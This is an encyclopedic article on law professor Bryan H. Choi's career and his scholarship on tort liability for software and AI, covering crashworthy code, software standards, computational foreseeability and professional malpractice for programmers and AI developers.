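# Bryan H. Choi: career and work on software and AI liability law

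## Education, career and the legal questions he works on

Bryan H. Choi is an American law professor who studies who should pay when software or artificial intelligence causes harm. He teaches at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder. He came to law from programming, and his first degree is in computer science. The main question in his research is "how do we make software safer for ordinary people?", according to *Choi, Bryan*, a biography from Ohio State, his previous university.

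Most of his answers rely on tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever is responsible, even without a contract. He has argued that engineers should design the software in self-driving cars and similar machines on the assumption that it will fail, an approach he calls crashworthy code. He has also asked whether courts should judge programmers and AI developers the way they judge doctors, and who should be responsible for harm from code that its authors gave away.

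Choi is a Professor of Law at the University of Colorado Law School, according to his current faculty page, *Bryan H. Choi*. The school's *Curriculum Vitae for Bryan H. Choi*, where the latest talk dates from June 2025, lists him as an associate professor with tenure, as does *Bryan H. Choi*, his contributor page at Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Professor of Law is the title to use because he joined Colorado as an associate professor and the faculty page is newer.

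### From Harvard to Colorado

Choi graduated from Harvard in 2003 with an A.B. in computer science. Before law school, he worked as a software developer on Army Knowledge Online, the US Army's web portal. He earned his J.D. from Harvard Law School in 2007, where he won the prize for the best paper in intellectual property and edited notes for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. The journal published his first article, *The Grokster Dead-End*, in 2006. Its title refers to a 2005 Supreme Court case about when makers of file-sharing software are liable for their users' copyright infringement.

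He practiced for a year at the Washington office of the law firm Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher (2007–2008). He then clerked for two federal appeals judges, Leonard I. Garth of the Third Circuit (2008–2009) and William C. Bryson of the Federal Circuit (2009–2010). The Federal Circuit hears nearly all American patent appeals.

Choi began his academic career at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a research center on law and technology, where he was a resident fellow from 2010 to 2012 and Director of Law and Media from 2012 to 2013. He then spent two years as a visiting associate professor at New York Law School and a year (2015–2016) as a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition. The Penn fellowship matters most for his later work because he supported research there on the security and privacy of cyber-physical systems, machines such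 as self-driving cars or insulin pumps whose software acts on the physical world. The National Science Foundation and Intel funded that research.

Ohio State hired Choi in 2016 as an assistant professor, gave him tenure in 2021 and made him a full professor in 2025. He left for Colorado that August.

At Ohio State, Choi held his main appointment in the Moritz College of Law and a second in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering. *Professor navigates engineering-law intersection*, a profile by the university's engineering college, called the arrangement the first of its kind at Ohio State and one of few in the country. An Ohio State data analytics institute, which was recruiting scholars who worked across disciplines, helped create it. Choi took an active part in the computer science department, teaching its students and serving on its graduate studies committee for three years.

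He launched the university's first law class for engineers, "Designing Cyber-Physical Systems for Tort Liability Law", in 2017 and taught it again in 2019. His course on intellectual property for computer engineers ran four times between 2018 and 2025, and in 2023 he added one on designing accountable software with tort law in mind. The 2017 course addressed how self-driving cars bring programmers into a part of the law they have rarely had to think about. When a car's software can kill someone, Choi told the college, "The programmer's decisions will be closely scrutinized." A master's student who took the class said it had changed how he designed products, because he now thought about how they would behave when they failed.

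### Phones and privacy first, then software

Choi's early scholarship dealt mainly with privacy and the government's access to evidence, and had little to do with accidents. *The Anonymous Internet* (2013) and *A Prospect Theory of Privacy* (2015) are about online identity and personal data. *For Whom the Data Tolls* (2015) proposed a single theory for two constitutional limits on how the government gets evidence: the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and the Fifth, which protects people from having to testify against themselves.

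In 2019 Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, argued in the *Texas Law Review* that a court may order a suspect to enter a phone's password once the government can show that the suspect knows it. Choi replied in the journal's online edition with a short article, *The Privilege Against Cellphone Incrimination*, which judges have cited. A year later two state supreme courts decided the question and reached opposite conclusions.

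The courts disagreed about what a person tells the police by unlocking a phone. In *Seo v. State* (2020), the Indiana Supreme Court held, three to two, that a woman did not have to unlock hers because doing so would have told the police that the files on it existed and were in her possession, and the state had not shown that it already knew this. The majority cited Choi's article. In *State v. Andrews* (2020), the New Jersey Supreme Court reached the opposite result, four to three. Its majority reasoned that a passcode reveals only that the defendant knows it, which prosecutors could prove without the defendant's help. Justice LaVecchia cited Choi's article in her dissent. Both opinions that cited the article therefore favored the phone's owner, though a citation alone does not show that the article changed any judge's mind.

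By then he had mostly moved on to software safety, which he took up around 2016 and 2017, soon after the Penn fellowship. He presented a first version of *Crashworthy Code* at a conference in Santa Clara in March 2017 and published the article in 2019, the same year as the reply to Kerr. Nearly all his articles since then have been about software and AI.

### Grants and policy work

The largest grant on his record is $750,000 from the National Science Foundation for 2021 to 2024, which he held with Lu Feng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. It supported work on accountability in safety-critical software, which can injure people if it fails. Choi and Feng also wrote *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, a paper for a 2025 AI conference, with three others. In tort law, foreseeability broadly means that careless people are liable for the kinds of harm they could have expected,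 but not for freak results. Smaller grants, of $10,000 to $25,000, went toward conferences that bring computer scientists and lawyers together, several of which Choi has helped run.

In 2020 Choi was a volunteer counsel to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to develop a national cybersecurity strategy. In its report that year, the commission recommended a law making the companies that assemble software and hardware liable for damage from flaws they knew about and had not patched. In March 2024 he moderated the panel on transparency and secure development at a symposium on software liability held by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The Biden administration had called for shifting more liability onto software makers in its cybersecurity strategy a year earlier.

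He named both among his proudest accomplishments in *Getting to Know Professor Bryan Choi*, a University of Colorado Law School interview from the time of his move. The law school, which employs him, describes his work as influential in policy discussions of national cybersecurity. His listed roles show that officials wanted him involved, but not that his ideas shaped what they wrote.

### The American Law Institute project

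Since 2025 Choi has also been an adviser on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, which may matter more to courts than any single article. The institute is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and academics, best known for its Restatements, which set out the rules that judges have developed case by case. Courts often cite the Restatements and sometimes adopt them. The institute's council approved the AI project in October 2024, and *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Choi among the advisers, along with judges, other professors, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

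The project is a set of "principles" and not a Restatement because there are too few AI cases to restate. Its reporter (the scholar chiefly responsible for drafting it), Mark Geistfeld of New York University, described its origins on Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr. After ChatGPT came out, the Carnegie Foundation and the RAND Corporation worried that AI companies assumed they had no legal duties until Congress acted. The two organizations held a conference in Palo Alto, where Geistfeld and a few other tort scholars told industry insiders that tort law already applied to them. Some insiders said they would welcome a clearer account of what it required.

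Geistfeld and his associate reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, are trying to supply one by working out what existing doctrine implies for AI. One draft principle is that common-law tort rules apply to AI models and systems. Another would require anyone who distributes, provides or releases a model to take reasonable care. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers only bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other work.

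The American Law Institute's AI project is still at an early stage. The reporters took their second preliminary draft to a meeting on June 26, 2026. According to the institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026), that draft has eight sections, and the reporters rebuilt its opening chapter around AI models and systems instead of computer algorithms. The other chapter addresses whether AI is a product or a service but does not yet define a defect. The institute's members voted on drafts from several other projects at their annual meeting in May 2026, but not on any from the AI project. The next meeting of advisers is scheduled for October 30. The council and then the members must still approve each part. Geistfeld expects the project to take "easily a decade", though he thinks courts will start citing the drafts well before then.

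### What an injured person has to prove

Choi's proposals all start from negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. Suppose a bug makes an insulin pump give a patient twice the right dose. To win, the patient must prove all four elements of negligence: that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty (perhaps by skipping a test that any sensible team would have run), that the breach caused the overdose, and that the overdose harmed the patient.

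Judges decide whether a duty exists by considering the relationship between the two sides, how much control the defendant had and the setting, according to a discussion of AI claims in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. If there is a duty, the dispute is often about the standard of care. The ordinary standard is reasonable care, under which a jury decides whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would. This standard is hard to apply to software because jurors must decide how much testing is enough. Choi's work on malpractice is largely an attempt to find a better one.

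Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American law reserves this for a few situations, such as blasting with explosives.

Products liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product, falls somewhere in between. If one pump leaves the factory with a cracked part, the maker's carefulness is no defense. If the whole design is bad, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which is much like a negligence inquiry. According to Geistfeld, products liability differs from negligence because it concerns the product itself rather than conduct. A manufacturer's safety decisions end up inside a physical product, so a court can examine the product without asking how its makers behaved.

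Nobody has settled which side of this line software falls on. When the American Law Institute restated products liability in the 1990s, it declined to write a rule for software and left the matter to the courts. Many courts have since used negligence for claims about apps and algorithms, according to Fathom, an AI policy group, but the law is changing. Geistfeld points to the social media addiction verdicts of spring 2026, in cases that treated the platforms' algorithms as defective products. The question is much harder for a downloaded program or a chatbot than for the pump, which is plainly a product.

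### Why so few software cases reach a jury

Two rules stop most claims over bad software long before anyone argues about care or defects.

Contract is the first obstacle. Nearly all software comes with a license, which the user accepts by clicking a button or opening the package. The typical license disclaims any promise that the program works, rules out compensation for indirect losses such as missed business, and caps any other compensation at the price of the software. American courts usually enforce these terms. In a well-known case from 2000, the construction company M.A. Mortenson had submitted a bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its bidding software. The Washington Supreme Court held the company to the license, which limited its recovery to the fee it had paid.

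When a license blocks a customer's contract claim, the customer might sue in tort instead, but the economic loss rule often blocks that claim too. Under this rule, a plaintiff generally cannot recover in negligence or products liability for a purely financial loss, one without injury to a person or damage to other property. The US Supreme Court gave the standard reasons in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about faulty ship turbines. When a product merely fails to work, the buyer has lost only the benefit of the bargain and could have negotiated for a warranty. Without some limit, a seller might also owe money to everyone down the line who lost business. Most software failures cause purely financial loss, as when a program crashes, data disappears, and a company loses a week of sales.

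Both obstacles are much weaker when software causes physical injury. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has suffered bodily harm and never agreed to a software license. Even when the injured person is the buyer, the sales law in nearly every state presumes that a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable. It makes no such presumption about commercial losses. Cyber-physical systems were therefore a natural place for Choi to begin, and the American Law Institute's project uses the same distinction to set its scope.

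Some scholars want to move that line. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose AI models. He argues that products liability fits badly where a developer releases a model openly or uses it only in-house, and that strict liability gives too little weight to the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. But he also wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Fraud by an AI agent would be an obvious example. Choi is working on the other obstacle. In the interview with his new law school, he listed "rethinking contractual limitations on software liability" among his current projects.

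## Crashworthy code and the lack of agreed safety standards

When a software failure injures someone, the license and the economic loss rule are mostly irrelevant, and the court has to decide what the maker did wrong. Choi argued in *Crashworthy Code* (2019) that courts should ask whether programmers designed the software to do as little harm as possible when an error occurs, rather than treat the error itself as the wrong, because no one can write complex software without errors.

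### Why an error is poor evidence of carelessness

The argument starts from the complexity of software. A program with just thirty independent yes-or-no settings has more than a billion possible combinations, and real programs have far more. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these and cannot assume that the rest will behave the same way. A bridge that holds a ten-ton truck will hold a nine-ton one, but one wrong character in a program may do nothing for years and then crash the whole system. However careful they are, developers therefore cannot guarantee that a program will never crash.

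Choi argues that jurors cannot safely infer carelessness from a software error, as they often do from other mistakes, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. A company could spend any amount on quality assurance and "still emerge with errors so basic a jury would be appalled", while a sloppy team might avoid such errors by luck. If jurors cannot tell careful companies from careless ones by their errors, making companies pay for errors gives them little reason to take more care. Choi expects such verdicts to delay self-driving cars and delivery drones without improving their software.

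Makers can, however, design software to stay safe, or to limit the damage, after errors they cannot prevent. Engineers call this fault tolerance, and Choi would make companies liable for failing to provide it.

The premise about complexity is not very controversial. Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (*New York University Law Review*) that almost all commentators accept that some errors are inevitable. Engineers can prove mathematically that certain programs match a written specification, but nobody can write an exact specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

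The step about juries is weaker, because some errors come from obvious carelessness. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled computers around the world. It seems to have been rushed and untested, and a jury could call that careless without knowing much about software. Choi's argument is most persuasive for errors that remain after serious testing.

### Three positions he rejects

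Choi presents his proposal as a way out of a three-sided argument. Margot Kaminski summarized the three sides in a warm review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend each other's work. Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado, where Choi now also teaches.

One side, which Choi calls consumer protectionism, holds that once there is no human driver, the company should pay for every accident its software causes. It argues that the company is best placed to prevent accidents and can spread the cost across all its customers. This view usually leads to strict liability or no-fault insurance. Choi thinks neither is workable.

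Technology protectionists fear that lawsuits will kill off valuable inventions, so they want immunity for companies, often with a government agency overseeing safety in place of the courts. Choi thinks tort law can push companies to reduce risk without ruining them, and he later argued that an agency would not know what to require.

Others would leave the law as it is. Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, for example, argues that existing tort and contract law is, with a few narrow exceptions, "very well equipped" for self-driving cars. Choi agrees that courts can adapt, but he wants to know how. Negligence and products liability both require courts to decide whether the maker should have prevented the error, a question he thinks they cannot answer well.

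### What the car cases decided

Choi found his alternative in lawsuits over car crashes. For a long time, American carmakers defended themselves against injury claims by arguing that the car had not caused the crash. A federal appeals court accepted this defense in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), reasoning that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, so the maker had no duty to design for them.

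Two years later another appeals court disagreed in *Larsen v. General Motors*. Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column into his head. He said the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. The court held that carmakers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to limit the injuries, though they need not build a car that never crashes. This duty became known as crashworthiness.

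Under the *Larsen* rule, the maker owes compensation only for injury beyond what a properly designed car would have allowed. This can be very hard to determine. Courts split on what to do when nobody can separate the extra injury from the rest, and the American Law Institute eventually sided with the injured. Its position was that the maker should pay for all of the harm if the evidence does not permit a division. The doctrine also had determined critics, including Hoenig and Werber (1971), who called it "untenable" in the subtitle of *Automobile Crashworthiness*. It still prevailed, and the court that had decided *Evans* reversed its position in 1977.

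Choi took two lessons from these cases. A court can hold a company liable for failing to limit harm even when the company could not have prevented the accident. A court can also judge one part of what happened without deciding whether the whole design was good.

### Applying the test to a self-driving car

Engineers have worked on fault tolerance for decades. A watchdog timer restarts a program that has stopped responding. A program can save its state periodically and return to the last good version after an error. Separate teams can write the same function independently, so that the system can use the result most versions agree on. If these methods fail, a machine can switch to a simple, safe action, as when a self-driving car pulls over. Choi would have courts inspect the code to see whether its makers used known methods like these.

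Suppose a self-driving car is traveling at 40 miles an hour at dusk. Its object detector, the software that identifies what the cameras see, mistakes a cyclist for a shadow, and the car hits her.

Under what Choi calls a "crashproof" standard, the court asks whether the company should have prevented the mistake. The cyclist's expert testifies that the company should have trained the detector on more dusk pictures. The company's expert replies that the company used millions of them and that every detector misses something. Both may be right, and the jury has no way to decide how many missed cyclists are too many.

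The car also had radar, which detected a solid object ahead. The crashworthy question is whether, given the mistake, the software compared the radar with the cameras and slowed the car when they disagreed. If it ignored the radar and kept going, and slowing would have cut the speed at impact to 15 miles an hour, the car hit her with about seven times the energy it would otherwise have had. The company would then owe her for the difference between the injuries she suffered and the milder ones she would have had.

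Suppose the car did slow down, and the cyclist broke her leg anyway. Under Choi's test the company would probably owe her nothing, although its detector failed badly and she did nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks companies should pay for accidents their machines cause will find this hard to accept.

### Does reasonableness come back?

Choi's crashworthiness approach still runs into the lack of agreed safety standards to some extent. According to Kaminski's summary in Jotwell, courts would look for "reasonable" fault tolerance, so experts will still disagree about how much is enough. They might disagree, for example, about whether a car should have had a third kind of sensor or how long it may wait before braking. The safety checks are also software, so they have bugs too, and a lawsuit about one of those bugs looks much like the lawsuit Choi wanted to avoid.

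In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran each version on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, so majority voting, a well-known safety technique, protects less than one might hope. Still, whether a car compares its radar with its cameras is a much narrower question than whether its maker tested enough, and an expert can answer it by checking the code.

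No court appears to have adopted Choi's test for software, and Kaminski described crashworthiness in 2019 as a doctrine for vehicle accidents. The closest case came in 2013, when an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over a Toyota Camry that had accelerated out of control, killing a passenger and injuring the driver. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, testified about bugs in the throttle software and safety checks that could miss them. Toyota settled before the jury considered punitive damages, so no appeals court decided whether weak safety checks would have been enough on their own to establish liability.

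### Lost money and stolen data

Choi designed the test for physical injuries, and it helps much less when the loss is financial. CrowdStrike's update cost businesses roughly $10 billion. The security experts Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier pointed out afterward that the company could have limited the damage by sending the update to 1 percent of its users first, then 10 percent, then everyone. That kind of staged release is effectively fault tolerance. But the economic loss rule would usually stop a lawsuit over purely financial losses before a court asked whether the company had taken enough care.

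Musser would deal with this by limiting who can sue. Developers would owe a duty only to people who have a contract with them, or something close to one, and courts would judge their work by malpractice-like standards. Musser also thinks scholars have spent too much time defining reasonable care and too little on who is owed it. That is a fair challenge to Choi, whose work is mostly about the standard of care.

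Security breaches are a harder case. Crashworthiness applies no matter who caused the crash, and one could extend it to attacks by hackers. For example, a company that encrypts its customers' data limits what a thief can do with it. But most proposals for software liability, including the one from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Choi assisted, depend on whether a hacker exploited a flaw.

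Musser shows how odd the results can be by comparing CrowdStrike with Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company. In 2017 hackers backed by the Russian state inserted the NotPetya malware into Linkos's accounting software, and the malware also caused about $10 billion in losses. Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped them, yet most of the proposals would expose it, but not CrowdStrike, to liability. A test based on limiting damage would at least apply the same standard to both companies. Courts applying tort law would still be reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime. Musser considers this reluctance especially strong where the defendant would owe nothing for carelessly causing the same loss itself.

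### Why a federal agency may not have the answer

Choi doubts that government agencies would do better than juries at defining careful software development. In *Institutional Choice for Software Safety Standards* (2022), he argues that agencies usually have an advantage over courts because they can gather experts, write one rule for everyone and enforce it efficiently. All three advantages depend on the experts knowing what works. He thinks software experts do not, and that putting more of them in one agency will not help. He would rather have someone collect evidence of what developers actually do, an idea that leads to his work on malpractice.

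His main example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for precise measurement. He told its history in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), which Lawfare first published in March 2024. In 1965 Congress instructed the agency to write uniform computing standards for the federal government. Over the next two decades NIST issued more than 120 standards, and nearly all have since been withdrawn.

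Federal attempts to standardize programming languages show what went wrong. NIST made COBOL the first federal standard language in 1972 and expected it to dominate for years. It didn't approve FORTRAN and BASIC until 1980, or C until 1991, when programmers were already using it. The Defense Department required its programmers to use Ada, a language it had developed itself, but many projects ignored the order, and the department dropped the requirement in 1997.

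The agency's attempts to standardize the whole process of writing software were no more successful. It could list kinds of tests, but in effect it told each vendor to write its own plan for using them. Encryption was the major exception, because an encryption method is a small, mathematical piece of software and a laboratory can check whether a product implements it correctly.

NIST's recent work avoids rules almost entirely. Its Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014 on President Obama's orders, has an organization describe its current defenses and the ones it would like to have. Under the framework, the organization should either fix newly discovered security flaws or document them as "accepted risks". For details, the framework refers to another NIST document, which lets the organization set its own deadline for fixing a flaw. A hospital that fixes serious flaws within two days and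 one that takes six months could both truthfully say that they follow the framework.

This is why Choi thinks the framework cannot serve as a standard of care, since a company must be able to fail a standard. He makes the same complaint about NIST's later frameworks for secure software development and for AI, which are also voluntary and let the user set the important thresholds.

Others attribute NIST's caution to federal law, which since 1995 has directed agencies to prefer standards written by private bodies, and to an industry that may exaggerate how hard software is to standardize. Choi answers that the law still lets NIST write its own standards when the private ones are inadequate, and that NIST failed to standardize software even in the 1970s and 1980s, when it had more influence. This is a good answer, but some of his own evidence suggests industry influence. He writes that Microsoft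 led the work on the secure development framework to head off stricter alternatives. Lack of knowledge and industry pressure could both explain NIST's caution.

The history also raises a problem for *Crashworthy Code*. Experts have never agreed on how to test software, so they may not agree on how to make it tolerate faults either. NIST's successes suggest a partial answer, since they all involved narrow tasks with results that someone could check. Some fault-tolerance techniques are similarly narrow and checkable, unlike a general duty to be fault tolerant.

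### The argument over safe harbors

These doubts matter most for safe harbors, rules that shield companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. In 2018 Ohio passed one that gives a business a defense to data breach lawsuits if its written security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The law lists three NIST publications first. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a national safe harbor for software makers. According to the text quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), the safe harbor would draw on current best practices such as NIST's secure development framework.

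Choi objects that a company can meet a framework like this by documenting what it already does. The company would gain protection from lawsuits, and its customers might get nothing in return. He does not rule out a safe harbor based on something firmer, but he doubts that anyone can find a single standard for all software.

Supporters of safe harbors see more agreement on standards than Choi does. The law professor William McGeveran argued in 2019 that NIST's framework and the industry's own standards coexist without conflict because security experts broadly agree on the core of what companies should do. That is plausible for data security, which is a smaller subject than software quality in general.

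In *Shields Up for Software* (2023), Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky propose adding an "inverse safe harbor" that would make developers automatically liable if they engage in defined worst practices. This avoids part of Choi's objection, because people who cannot agree on the best way to build software may still agree that nobody should ship a million devices with the same password. Choi considers it tenuous to treat failure to follow a NIST framework as proof of carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that companies that ignore the frameworks do worse. That is a good reason not to base the list of worst practices on NIST's frameworks, but it is a weaker objection to a short list of specific blunders. Teplinsky also criticized the framework, writing in 2023 that voluntary compliance had largely failed to produce effective cybersecurity.

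Choi is more hopeful about standards for AI because its core methods are mathematical, like those of encryption, and because relatively few people and techniques mattered when he wrote. He suggested that NIST study how the handful of leading companies build their models and publish its findings.

### Putting numbers on foreseeability

Choi and four coauthors, who are computer scientists and engineers, have also tried to find a way to compute foreseeability, the part of negligence law that excuses defendants from liability for freak results. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects some AI developers to argue that they could not have foreseen an injury because the chain of events behind it was new or complex.

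Makers of self-driving cars currently simulate a kind of event, record the range of speeds, distances and other values, and treat anything within that range as foreseeable. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Computational Foreseeability* that this method can miss events people would foresee. Suppose a ball rolls into a quiet street, a child runs after it, and the car kills the child. If the simulations never included a child chasing a ball, the death counts as unforeseeable, even though drivers know that a child may follow a ball.

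They propose using the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. It compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If B is less than P × L, they count the harm as foreseeable.

To supply the numbers, experts would first build a library of driving situations and agree on how a reasonable self-driving car should behave in each. Human drivers are not the benchmark, because a car may predict movements better than a person but fail to understand a cyclist trying to make eye contact. The burden is the difference in cost between what the car did and what the reasonable car would have done, counting delay, discomfort and danger. The probabilities come from a moment when the car could still have avoided the accident. The losses come from the National Safety Council's estimates of what crashes cost, from $7,100 when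 nobody is hurt to $1,869,000 for a death.

The paper explains the method with two hypothetical versions of the child and the ball. In one, a car is speeding through a neighborhood, and in the other, a car is driving under the speed limit on a busy highway. The authors did not run an experiment.

| | Neighborhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of what the car did | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of braking hard | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
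| Burden (the difference) | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss (P × L) | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Unforeseeable |

The burden of braking is so high on the highway because the car behind would hit the self-driving car and could kill its passengers. The paper attributes the highway result partly to the lower chance of an accident, but the burden alone decides it. Even if the child were certain to die, the expected loss would be $1,869,000, less than the burden. Calling that death "unforeseeable" is strange. The numbers show that braking would have been as dangerous as not braking, and courts normally use the Hand formula to decide whether a precaution was worth taking.

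The method could still be useful in court. A company that says nobody could have predicted an accident would have to give its probabilities and costs, and the other side could challenge each one. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing, including suitable data, a way to choose the right moment before a crash, and a way to put the car's internal costs on the same scale as dollars. They also rely on a human expert to decide what a reasonable self-driving car would do, and in a lawsuit each side would hire its own expert.

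## When programmers and AI developers should be judged as professionals

When two such experts disagree, jurors must decide for themselves what a reasonable developer would have done. In a medical malpractice case, jurors decide only whether the doctor departed from practices that the field accepts, a standard lawyers call customary care. Choi thinks courts should judge programmers by this standard too, but he is less sure about AI developers.

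### What customary care changes

Under the reasonable care standard, an industry's custom is only evidence of what counts as careful. Choi's 2021 column for computer scientists in Communications of the ACM, *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's checklist and misses a serious defect. The jury can still find the inspector careless if it decides that the checklist is inadequate. This rule prevents a whole industry from avoiding liability just because a careless practice is customary. Judge Learned Hand relied on it in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when he held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though the industry had no custom of supplying them. If home inspectors were professionals in the legal sense, the jury would have to accept the checklist and decide only whether the inspector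 had followed it.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) describes several practical consequences. The injured person normally needs an expert witness to establish the custom, unless anybody would recognize the mistake. Many states also require a certificate of merit, in which a member of the profession vouches for the claim before a court will hear it. A defendant can rely on a minority school of thought. Suppose most programmers write tests after the code, a smaller group writes them first, and a bug slips past a team in the smaller group. An ordinary jury could call that team's method careless, but a malpractice jury would have to accept it as one of the field's recognized ways of working.

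All of that helps defendants, but malpractice law also takes away two of their best defenses. A professional cannot use a contract to escape a malpractice claim. The economic loss rule doesn't apply to malpractice either, as Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a primer for Lawfare. Licenses and the economic loss rule stop most claims over bad software today. If courts recognized programmers as professionals, a business that lost a week of sales to a bug might be able to sue, though it would need an expert to testify that the programmers had departed from customary practice. Choi's proposal could let many more cases into court but make each one harder to win.

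Choi thinks it is a mistake to describe malpractice as a higher standard, as lawyers often do. Tobey, for example, defines it in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) as a matter of "heightened duties". The abstract of Choi's main article on the subject, *Software as a Profession* (2020), instead calls professional status "a standard of deference, not a standard of heightened duty". Reasonable care already takes the defendant's skills into account, so malpractice would add nothing if it only meant comparing a doctor with a competent doctor. A profession's customs may be stricter than a jury would demand in some respects and laxer in others.

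### Who counts as a professional

American courts have consistently refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading case, *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal judge in New Jersey listed the marks of a profession, including long formal training, licensing, a code of ethics and a system for disciplining members, and found that programmers did not have them.

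Many people in computing concluded that they should acquire them. The Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, rewrote its code of ethics the same year. The drafters hoped the new code would win members public respect and "increased social and economic rewards". Some members pushed for state licenses and exams.

Choi argues that this reasoning is backwards. The judge's list goes back to early twentieth-century sociologists who were trying to distinguish "gentlemanly" occupations from common ones. Later sociologists attacked it as snobbish and lacking any theory. The list doesn't fit the history either. When courts first developed malpractice law, doctors and lawyers had little prestige, fought among themselves and had not settled how to train or discipline their members. Plenty of other occupations have since adopted licenses and ethics codes without persuading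 courts to judge them as professionals.

An ethics code also has little legal force until courts recognize the profession. A jury applying the reasonable care standard can find a programmer careless no matter how ethical the programmer was. Once courts decide cases by professional custom, a code that programmers follow in practice helps define what the law requires of them.

Choi's own test is about the nature of the work. Courts should recognize a profession when:

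1. practitioners have to use judgment because knowledge in the field is uncertain;
2. some bad outcomes are unavoidable as a result; and
3. the service is vital to society even though those outcomes occur.

Barbers fail the test because they can do their job without injuring anyone. Electricians can cause fires, but they fail because they largely agree on how to prevent them, so a jury can tell when one has been careless. Tiger keepers do dangerous and unpredictable work, but they fail because society could manage without it. Doctors and lawyers pass all three parts, since even good ones lose patients and cases, and people in desperate situations need them to keep trying.

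He thinks software developers pass too, because errors survive careful testing, experts have never agreed on how to build software safely, and people would suffer badly without software. His early talks made a narrower claim, before he settled on software in general. His *Curriculum Vitae* from the University of Colorado Law School lists "The Case for Cyber-Physical Professionals" in March 2019 and "The Case for Safety-Critical Software Professionals" that May.

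The broader claim fits the third condition less easily, because software runs phone games as well as insulin pumps. Choi answers that courts can decide case by case who belongs to the profession, as they have done with dentists and nurse practitioners, and that different kinds of software can have different customs. Medicine is similarly mixed, and a surgeon who does only cosmetic work gets the same deference as one who treats gunshot wounds.

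A bigger difficulty is that courts may be deferring less to custom. Choi acknowledges that they have stopped deferring to architects and engineers in some cases, and cites the law professor Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that reasonable care was gradually replacing custom even for doctors. Critics also fear a "conspiracy of silence", in which members of a profession protect each other. Choi concedes the danger but thinks the alternatives are worse when nobody can judge the work objectively. The danger is serious for software, where releasing a product early and fixing it later is common practice. Courts applying a customary care standard would still catch blunders so obvious that no expert needs to explain them.

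### Is building AI the same kind of work?

*AI Malpractice* applies the test to AI modelers, Choi's term for people who build and train AI models. He first presented the paper in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT came out, and many of its examples are systems that recognize images or make predictions.

Programmers write each line of conventional software for a purpose, whereas an AI modeler sets up a learning process. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by numerical weights. The modeler chooses the number of layers and units, a loss function that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and a method for adjusting the weights to reduce that error. During training, a computer runs through the data and changes the weights a little at a time. If the result is poor, the modeler changes the settings or the data and tries again.

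Choosing the settings takes some judgment. No theory predicts which ones will work best, and trying them all would cost too much, so modelers rely on trial and error and on what has worked before. But they usually choose from a short list. PyTorch, a popular software library, comes with 21 loss functions and 30 activation functions (the rules for when a unit fires), and most modelers adjust the weights with some version of stochastic gradient descent. Choi cites research suggesting that most settings make little difference on most data sets.

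Training data can go wrong in three ways. It can be incorrect, as when someone labels a dog as a cat. It can be insufficient, which is why some facial recognition systems have done worse on darker faces. Or it can be illegitimate, because someone collected it without consent or because it reflects past discrimination, a common complaint about crime-prediction software. When data is scarce, modelers often create more by rotating or flipping the images they have, and careless work here can teach the model something false. Choi still considers much of the data work rote. Companies often give it to low-skilled workers or reuse existing collections such as ImageNet, which has more than 14 million labeled images.

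Choi sees the biggest contrast between AI and ordinary software in testing. A modeler typically trains on 50 to 80 percent of the data and uses the rest to check how often the model is right. He argues that this works because a neural network is a smooth mathematical function, so its results on a sample are evidence of how it will handle similar cases, whereas ordinary programs can fail at any point without warning.

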